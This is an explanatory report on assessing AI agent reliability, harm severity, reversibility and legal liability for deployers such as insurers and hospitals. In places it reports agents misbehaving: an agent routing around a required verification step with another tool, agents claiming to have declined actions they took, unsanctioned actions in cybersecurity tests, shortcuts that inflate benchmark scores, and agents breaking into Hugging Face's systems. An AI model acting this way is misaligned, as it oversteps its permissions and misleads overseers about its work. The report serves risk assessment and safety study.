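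That half-minute is an extrapolation, too unreliable to plan around. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, where a small change in measured success can change the horizon greatly. Requiring a higher success rate does shorten the horizon, but it is unclear by how much.

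Newer models have much longer horizons. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, and reports that horizons had been doubling every four months. If that rate holds and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as GPT-5's, new models' 80% horizons will match today's 50% horizons in about ten months. METR reports very similar trends at both levels. Models would therefore reach a given horizon at the reliability a deployer needs well after they reach it at 50%, so an insurer should ask which success rate a quoted horizon refers to.

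### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because each step is another chance to fail. If errors are independent and an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes n steps without error with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
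| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

To complete 50 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

Errors are often not independent. If the claims agent misreads a diagnosis early on, several later steps will be wrong for the same reason. This clustering makes a run without errors more likely than the table shows, but it also makes the failed runs worse. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step task contains 0.5 wrong steps on average. If wrong steps always came in groups of ten, 95% of runs would succeed and the other 5% would contain ten wrong steps each.

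The formula can also overestimate an agent's chance of success, because reliability per step may fall as a task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after the chatbot's behavior drifted in long sessions. An assessor who measured per-step reliability on short tasks and raised it to the fiftieth power would miss such a decline.

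An agent's ability to recover from errors matters at least as much as how often it makes them. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 80% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.2% per step, and it completes 50 steps successfully about 90% of the time, compared with 60% without repairs.

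Agents can recover from mistakes more easily in software work because a faulty program usually produces an error message or fails a test. If the claims agent wrongly refused a claim, it would send the letter and move to the next file, and the only sign of the error might be a complaint weeks later. An agent also cannot recover by itself from a step with outside effects, such as a payment that has left the account. A recovery rate from coding tasks should therefore not be used in an estimate for claims. The insurer would do better to test whole claims from start to finish, which captures the combined effect of clustering, drift and recovery without a formula.

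### Broken rules and their severity

An insurer cannot judge from task success whether an agent kept to its limits, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. For example, it might pay a valid claim without checking who was asking for the money. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure safety separately, with two scores, each from 0 to 1.

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules set for it. The harm-severity score covers only the tasks with a violation. A language model reads the record of each one and rates the worst violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. Higher is safer on both scales, so despite its name, a harm-severity score of 0.9 means that violations were mild. The two scores combine into a measure of risk, on which higher is worse:

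risk = probability of a violation × expected severity = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm-severity score)

An agent with a compliance of 0.98 and a harm-severity score of 0.6 has a risk of 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. An agent with a compliance of 0.992 and a harm-severity score of 0 has the same risk, 0.008 × 1. Few insurers would treat the two as equivalent, because the first agent breaks rules in one task in 50, mostly in minor ways, while the second does so in one task in 125, always with the highest severity.

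Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare, catastrophic failures. Their risk formula has the same problem, because multiplying frequency by average severity hides how the harm is distributed. Their weights make this worse by counting the most severe violation only four times as much as a low-severity one. An assessor should read the frequency and average severity scores side by side and use their product, if at all, only to compare agents with similar kinds of violations.

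The results on safety were better than those on consistency. Recent models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models had the highest compliance. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge, refund or other amount of money, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent pay claims. A language model judged the records, and each benchmark was run with only one software setup. Rabanser and colleagues list both as limitations.

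### Volume and events that never occur in testing

At an error rate of 0.1%, the claims agent is expected to make 200 wrong decisions a year on average. If errors are independent, the yearly total will usually fall between about 170 and 230. If one faulty update can cause thousands of errors at once, the same average could come from several years with few errors and one with thousands, so a first year with few errors would be weak evidence of low risk.

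The insurer can measure a rate of 0.1% with a few thousand rechecked claims. The harder problem is an event that has not occurred in testing, such as a payment above the limit. Zero failures in n trials does not mean a probability of zero. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

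(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if an agent completes n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 600 failures a year across 200,000 claims. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is no more than one a year, the insurer would need 600,000 trials without a failure, which is three years' worth of claims.

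The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Repeated runs of a small set of tasks are not independent. A model that broke no rules in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks would have 130 clean runs and an apparent upper bound of 2.3%. But if its behavior depends mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to 26 trials, which gives a bound of about 11%.

An assessor can get further by dividing a rare event into stages and testing each one under conditions that make it common. For a payment beyond the agent's authority:

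probability = chance that a claim presents the opportunity × chance that the agent takes it × chance that the controls fail to stop it

Suppose past records show that one claim in 1,000 gives the agent an opportunity to get around its limit. Testers plant several hundred such claims, and the agent tries to get around the limit in 2% of them. They then send a few hundred forbidden requests directly to the payment system, and 5% get through. Multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-million chance per claim that the agent gets around the limit, or one event every five years at 200,000 claims a year. Ordinary trials could not have produced this estimate, because too many would be needed. The estimate assumes that the planted claims are realistic and that the controls fail no more often against the agent than against the testers. If a capable agent searches for a gap, the 5% figure could be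 far too low.

A rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs, or about 8%, but those runs all used one cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. The figure describes how agents behave when they have such an opportunity, so multiplying it by 200,000 claims would not give a meaningful estimate of unsanctioned actions.

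### From the test to the job

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody can list the web pages, tools and requests that a general-purpose agent will meet. There is therefore no fixed mix of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. The insurer is better placed than most because it can test its agent on last year's claims. But the mix of claims will change as new treatments appear, and it may also change as claimants learn which wording gets the agent to approve a claim.

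Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR describes its own tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success that a program can check. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Lassiter and Bent note in their survey that some test scores are also inflated because agents find shortcuts that evaluations seldom detect.

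Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than benchmarks imply. He says that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and research at an AI company is unlike claims handling. Still, his conclusion is consistent with METR's own caveats, so a deployer has good reason to treat a benchmark score as optimistic until its own data show otherwise.

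The usual remedy is a trial period in which staff approve each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The trial uses real claims, but unlike in full deployment, someone is checking each decision. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when that changes. They took 157 records of agents using tools in which a risk had arisen without any attacker, and cut each off just before a critical decision. They then rewrote the scenarios to alter one feature at a time, such as the number of people affected or whether anyone could review the action first. This produced 1,249 test items, and 20 models had to supply the next thought and action for each. A panel of language models, which the researchers checked against human judgments, decided whether each action was safe.

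When Shang and colleagues removed the review that came before an action, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe. An action that is safe when a person will check it can be unsafe when it takes effect at once, so a model can fail by acting as it did before, without becoming more reckless. Models also acted unsafely much more often when there was no safe way to fulfill the request than when there was one. The share of unsafe actions rose from 5–7% to 27–40% among the most advanced models, and from 12–22% to 58–83% among general open-weight models, which anyone can download.

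These percentages are not frequencies for agents at work, because the researchers deliberately chose risky scenarios and the models wrote their next action without operating any real tools. Still, the finding about review points to a weakness in the trial period. If staff correct the agent's proposals during the trial, the insurer should record the uncorrected proposals and calculate the agent's error rate from them. The rate after corrections measures the agent and the staff together, and it will no longer apply once the staff stop checking.

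## Severity, reversibility and physical safety

A wrongly refused blood test and a wrongly refused cancer operation count the same in an error rate. To distinguish them, the insurer has to estimate severity, which has several parts that can change separately. AURA-Eval, Shang and colleagues' test of how models respond when a scenario becomes riskier, is built around six dimensions. One of them, harm intensity, concerns what the action itself does, and the other five concern the conditions in which it happens.

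| Dimension | Meaning | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How harmful the action's direct output is | A message with a scheduling error | A message with leaked passwords |
| Scale | How many people, files or systems the action touches directly | One recipient | Every employee |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenseless the affected person or thing is | An adult who knows technology well | A child |
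| System dependency | How much else relies on the affected thing | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight | How far anyone can stop the action before it takes effect | A mandatory confirmation | Automatic execution |
| Reversibility | How far the affected thing can be restored | A file in the recycle bin | Confidential information made public |

A wrongly refused operation has high harm intensity and a scale of one patient. If the cause is an outdated coverage rule, thousands of patients may receive the same refusal. Patients who are confused or very ill are more susceptible because they are less able to appeal.

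Clear boundaries between the dimensions help an assessor avoid counting one fact twice. For example, having backups affects reversibility but not the sensitivity of the data. Irreversible actions are not always severe. Permanently deleting unimportant cache files, for instance, does little damage.

Oversight fits less well as a dimension of severity. If severity means how bad a harm is once it occurs, oversight belongs with likelihood. A person who can stop a refusal letter makes the harm less likely, but the patient is no better off if the letter goes out anyway. The six dimensions also have no weights, although *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a separate framework despite its name, combines such scores in a weighted sum.

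### Whether agents take more care as the stakes rise

When Shang and colleagues altered a scenario, they changed only the user's words and the results of the agent's actions, and kept the agent's own earlier steps as they were. They then used three models to check that only the intended dimension had changed.

In one record, a user asked the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. A video-editing program was still running, and the agent clicked through a warning that work might be lost. In a version where the shutdown would have interrupted a half-finished database migration, the agent waited. In another, where the shutdown ran without any prompt, the agent told the user to save their work but did not stop the shutdown.

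In scenarios with no safe way to fulfill the request, models acted unsafely in an average of 38% of cases when the harm was more intense, 41% when the target was more susceptible, 57% when the action affected more people or things, and 60% when oversight was weaker. These averages come from different scenarios, so they are only roughly comparable.

In a matched comparison, 14 of 78 cases that models had handled safely became unsafe when the scale increased, even though greater scale should have made the models more cautious. This count leaves out any cases that went from unsafe to safe, so it doesn't measure the net effect of scale, but it does show that greater scale doesn't reliably make models more careful. In 77% of the unsafe responses to changes in scale or oversight, the model's written reasoning showed no concern about the risk. In another 22%, the model identified the risk and went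 ahead.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar lack of caution with a different design. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other, one changed detail means it should refuse or ask for clarification. About half the pairs called for an action that changes something, such as deleting a file, and the rest called only for a report. When agents should have held back, those built on the 17 models tested did so in 58.5% of the cases where acting would have changed something and 61.8% of the cases that called only for a report. If the agents had been weighing the consequences, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

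Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, but an insurer should not assume that its agent will take more care when an error would be serious.

### Restoring data and taking back effects

An action is technically reversible if someone can restore the data, and practically reversible if someone can take back its effect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely:

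- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever acted already has the authority to restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Backups satisfy only the first condition.

| Action | Can the data be restored? | Can the effect be taken back? | When does it become too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database that has backups | Yes, up to the last backup | Mostly, if nobody relied on the missing records | When the backups expire |
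| Emailing a patient's file to an outsider | The sender's mailbox can be | No, once the outsider has read it | Often within minutes |
| Signing a contract | The unsigned file can be | Only with the other side's consent, a right to cancel or a payment | When a cancellation period ends or the other side acts on the contract |
| Refusing a treatment | Yes, by changing one field to "approved" | Only if the treatment would still work as well | When the patient gets worse or gives up |

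Technical and practical reversibility differ most for the refused treatment. The insurer's staff can correct the record in seconds, but by then the patient may have lost the chance of a cure. An assessor who considered only how easily the record can be corrected would rate the refusal as one of the agent's safest actions.

The contract is an intermediate case. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step, such as paying a cancellation fee, leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost that can be known in advance. The class can also depend on when someone tries to undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that estimates whether an agent's action could be undone. The software gives some actions credit for reversibility only while a stated condition holds. A free-cancellation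 period would be one such condition.

These classes do not measure severity. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible, so a letter approving a claim and a letter refusing one belong to the same class. The insurer has to rate the harm separately.

An undo command also needs testing in the setting where people will rely on it. In small experiments on artificial examples, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Their labels for 536 tools, drafted with AI assistance, are less dependable. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. The three conditions are useful to an assessor even if many of the labels are wrong.

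A better model can make mistakes rarer, but completed actions remain just as hard to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools can make them easier to undo, for example by adding a way to compensate for an action or by postponing the irreversible step. The insurer could send approvals at once but hold every refusal letter until the next morning, giving staff several hours to withdraw a refusal before the patient sees it.

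### Time to detection

A reversible error becomes irreversible if nobody finds it in time. The effect can be taken back only if:

time to detection + time to repair < time until the effect is permanent

If a patient needs an operation within 14 days and the insurer takes three days to correct a mistaken refusal, someone has to notice the error within 11 days. A complaint that arrives after six weeks is too late, even though the refusal is still just as easy to change in the database.

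Undoing an agent's action late can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent had edited and a simulated colleague had then changed. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole file erased the colleague's change every time. Merging the versions preserved the change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with its starting state would not have revealed the loss.

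The insurer is likely to find a repeated error sooner than an isolated one. Suppose an outdated rule makes the claims agent wrongly refuse 2% of claims, or about 11 a day, and staff recheck a random 5% of refusals and recognize every error they see. They have a 43% chance of seeing one of these errors on the first day and a 98% chance within a week. By then 77 patients have received wrong refusals, compared with about 660 if the fault lasts 60 days. Staff have only a 5% chance of rechecking an isolated error, so whether the insurer discovers it depends mostly on whether the patient complains.

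The agent's account may also delay detection. Liu and colleagues found runs in which an agent took an action and then claimed to have declined it. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in roughly one in ten runs where the agent should have refrained from making a change. An operator who read only the agent's messages would not know there was anything to undo, so the insurer should look for errors in the records of the payment and mailing systems.

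### How many real actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that the company's models had made through its commercial API. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

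The low figure partly reflects the work agents were doing. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where many actions are edits to files. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, a coding session with hundreds of edits counted far more than a short task that ended in a payment. Anthropic also could not inspect the underlying data by hand, link calls into complete sessions or tell real actions from tests. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and labels on single calls do not reflect how long an error went unnoticed.

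Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, they can affect a large share of tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs. If the claims agent made ten calls for each claim and the last one sent a letter, only 10% of its calls would be irreversible, but every completed claim would include one. A deployer should therefore count its own agent's irreversible actions rather than rely on Anthropic's figure.

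### Why physical safety is the hardest case

Anthropic's sample included groups of calls about moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories and responding to fires, though some of these may have been simulations. Physical harm is especially hard to manage because injuries and deaths can't be undone, and a chemical reaction can continue after someone has shut the agent down. People may have only seconds to detect a problem. Testers also can't measure the risk by letting accidents happen. ExxonMobil restricted its well-engineering agent to advice partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

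Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they are most concerned about risks to human life. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits, and prefer systems that leave people some control. Their argument rests on a review of products and research, not accident rates, so it supports the claim that risk grows more strongly than any claim about how much. It also gives a hospital or factory little help in choosing among the partly autonomous agents these researchers would accept, though safety engineers have older methods for making that choice.

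### Working up from failures and down from accidents

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from American military engineering in the 1940s, assessors list the ways each part or step of a system can fail and the effect of each failure. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. They multiply the three scores to decide which failures to address first.

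A hypothetical hospital agent calculates insulin doses and could either propose each dose to a nurse or set the pump itself. The scores below are illustrative and are given in the order severity × occurrence × detection.

| Failure | Agent proposes the dose | Agent sets the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Uses yesterday's blood-sugar reading | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 | 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 |
| Misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times the dose | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 | 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 |
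| Uses another patient's record | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 | 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 |

A nurse would probably notice a tenfold dose, so removing the nurse's check makes that failure's score 4.5 times as high. A dose meant for another patient may look normal, so the nurse's check does little to prevent that error. The hospital would need a different safeguard against it, such as scanning the patient's wristband, even if it kept the nurse's check.

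Multiplying the scores has a weakness, because they are ranks, not quantities. A severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5, and a potentially fatal error can look minor because its product is only 40. Assessors therefore often review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the accident. It treats safety as a problem of control, since accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Suppose an agent operates the cooling valve on a chemical reactor under a human operator's supervision. The analysts first name the loss to prevent (injured staff) and the hazard that could lead to it (an overheated reactor). They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each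 command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The agent does not open the valve when the reactor needs cooling.
- The agent closes the valve while the reaction is producing heat.
- The agent opens the valve too late.
- The agent stops the cooling too soon.

Finally, they work out how each could happen. The agent receives temperatures but no information about ingredients, so it might close the valve because the reactor is still cool while the operator is adding an ingredient by hand. Minutes later the reactor overheats. The agent, valve and thermometer have all worked as designed, so a list of possible part failures might have missed this accident. The plant could prevent it by telling the agent about added ingredients or by blocking the valve from closing while someone adds them. The same accident could happen if the agent only advised closing the valve and the operator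 trusted the advice.

### How much risk is tolerable

FMEA and STPA identify dangers, but plant operators also need a standard for how much risk they may leave in place. British safety law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

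A tolerability limit is the level of risk above which an activity should not continue, whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested limits on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of others. It considered risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Patients of the insurer or the hospital did not choose the agent, which is a reason to hold it to the stricter limit for the public.

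ALARP requires reducing risk even below the limit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the cooling agent exposes each of ten workers to a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death. An independent cut-off would reduce this to 1 in 50,000 and cost $20,000 a year. It would prevent 0.0018 expected deaths a year, a benefit of $18,000 if the plant values preventing a death at $10 million. The cut-off would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would still require it because $20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $18,000.

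It is hard to show that an agent meets such a limit. If the agent makes 50,000 valve decisions a year, keeping the annual chance of a fatal accident below 1 in 10,000 allows at most one fatal decision in 500 million. To demonstrate this, the plant would need 1.5 billion trials without a fatal decision, by the rule of three. In practice, it has to rely on protections that work independently of the agent, such as the cut-off.

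### Failures nobody listed

One possible objection to these methods is that they assume people can list what might go wrong. FMEA needs a list of failures, STPA needs a list of commands, and a tolerability limit needs a probability for each path to an accident. An agent built on a language model may do something that nobody listed. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool. An analyst might well have listed "verification fails" and assumed that the agent would then stop.

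The objection applies less to STPA than to FMEA because a reactor has few hazards, even if there are many ways to reach them. Safety cases address the objection more fully. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil and gas operators after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

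The main claim for the reactor would be that the agent cannot overheat it. The supporting argument would be that a cut-off with its own thermometer opens the valve at a set temperature, whatever the agent commands, and that the agent has no connection to the cut-off. The evidence would include test records and an inspection of the wiring. Nobody has to list the agent's possible mistakes with the valve, because the argument covers all of them. The argument would fail if the agent could reach the cut-off through another system, so the plant would still need to assess the agent's capability.

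Safety cases have failed before, partly because the people who write them usually want the system approved. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Someone with no stake in a system's approval should therefore try to refute its safety case.

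Even a sound case of this kind covers only harms that a fixed limit can prevent. A cap on the insulin pump would stop a tenfold dose but not an ordinary dose given to a patient who needs none, which can also be fatal. For that risk, the hospital would have to base its case on the agent's measured accuracy or the nurse's approval, and a nurse who sees a normal-looking dose may have no reason to question it.

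## Legal liability for what an agent does

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. If a hospital's agent gives a patient the wrong dose, or a shop's agent promises a customer money the shop does not owe, a court has to connect the act to a person or company. Courts can do this easily for promises, less easily for accidents, and only with difficulty for offenses that require intent. A deployer's legal exposure therefore depends on the kind of action as well as how much harm it does.

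### The agent as an instrument

In law, an agent is a person or organization that agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Lawyers, for example, are agents of their clients. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American common law, excludes software from this definition and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a company that places an order through an AI agent has placed the order itself, as if it had used a fax machine.

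The Restatement does not bind courts, and it qualifies its position with the words "at present". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that disagreed. Matthew Scherer, one of the critics Kolt discusses, argues that agency law already allows for agents who use their own judgment and sometimes disobey. Shawn Bayern replies that applying agency law to software would needlessly complicate the law's response to unexpected acts. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law strengthens as software becomes more autonomous.

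The dispute matters to deployers because a principal can usually disown what its agent did without authority, unless it led the other side to believe that the agent had that authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, therefore considers agency law unhelpful where AI systems are hardest to control. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that the instrument view, which treats an AI agent as a tool, works against companies because they cannot claim that their software went off on "a frolic of its own", the traditional phrase for an employee who abandons the job for private purposes.

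That conclusion is right for promises but too broad for accidents. An employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The owner of a tool is usually liable only if the owner was careless or a rule of strict liability applies. Suppose the hospital chose a well-tested agent and supervised it properly, but the agent still set a fatal dose. If a nurse had carelessly made the same mistake, the hospital would be liable. With the agent, the family might have to prove that the hospital's staff were careless or that the product was defective. Replacing an employee with an agent can therefore leave injured people with a weaker claim. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt also cites, would base liability on whether an AI agent's actions meet objective standards, because software has no intentions to examine.

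### Promises and contracts

Agency law distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that it has authority and the principal's own words or conduct caused that belief. The principal must then honor the act.

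Actual authority is hard to apply to software, because it is unclear what a language model believes. Apparent authority is easier to apply by analogy. A shop that puts an agent in a chat window labeled "Customer service" and lets it discuss refunds gives customers reason to think the agent can grant them. A limit in the agent's hidden instructions does not change what customers can reasonably believe. The size of the promise still matters, because few people could reasonably believe that the shop had agreed to pay a million dollars for a scratched table.

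American contract law covers electronic agents directly, without the analogy. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting or responding to a transaction without a person's review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If an insurer's AI agent accepts a supplier's terms online, the insurer will probably have to honor them.

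UETA also lets people undo some mistakes, but this mostly protects those who deal with a company's agent. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly and return what they received. The Act gives no matching right to a company whose own agent makes the same error. That company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew or should have known about the error.

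*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, shows how hard it can be to prove knowledge of a mistake when software makes the contract. A fault on a cryptocurrency platform led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform canceled the trades. The court held that the trades were binding. Because the software was deterministic, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and found no knowledge of a mistake. An agent built on a language model may need a different test, because its programmer cannot foresee its decisions in the same way.

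### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers involves Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket, traveled and claimed the refund, which Air Canada refused.

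Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

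Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. That is plausible, but the decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information. The claim also depended on carelessness, so a company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might defeat a similar one. That evidence would not help against a customer who had formed a contract with the agent, because breach of contract does not require carelessness.

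### Where the analogy with human agents fails

Kolt uses agency law to understand AI agents without claiming that courts should apply it to them directly. Agency law is most helpful in showing the limits of instructions. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, whom to sell to and what methods are acceptable. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. The law also lets human agents hand work to subagents only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. A deployer whose agent can start other agents needs an equivalent rule.

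In Kolt's view, the analogy with human agents fails when it comes to the methods the law uses to control agents. Fines, prison sentences and dismissal don't deter software. Developers could try to make an agent value its own money, but that would give it a motive to put its own interests ahead of its user's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Incentives also wouldn't help in many cases, because AI agents often fail through lack of competence rather than lack of motivation. Other AI agents could supervise those that act too fast for people to supervise, but they would introduce the same risks.

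The duty of loyalty also becomes harder to apply. A human agent must not help the other side in a deal without the principal's consent. But a customer's shopping agent and the shop's sales agent may both come from the same developer and run on its servers. Kolt leaves open whose interests such agents should serve. He concludes that penalties have to apply to the people and companies that design, operate and use agents, with liability divided among them.

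### Why "the AI did it" seldom works

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars them from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. The insurer could not defend against a patient's lawsuit by claiming that its agent acted on its own, but it could try to show that the patient's doctor sent the wrong file.

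Intent is the larger difficulty for plaintiffs. Dickinson Wright explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. An agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish a task, without the company running it knowing. A court can treat the intrusion as the company's act and still find that nobody at the company had the intent the offense requires. AB 316 does not solve this problem, because a company can argue that it did not know about the intrusion without arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

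### The suits against OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is testing the gap in court. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. LASST cites AB 316 in the complaint to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

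LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards for the test and then did not supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If true, this could show that OpenAI knew its agents might attack other systems. The claim may depend on whether the court accepts knowledge of that risk as enough, or requires that OpenAI knew a break-in was under way. If knowledge of the risk is enough, other deployers that switch off safeguards will also face greater legal risk under existing law.

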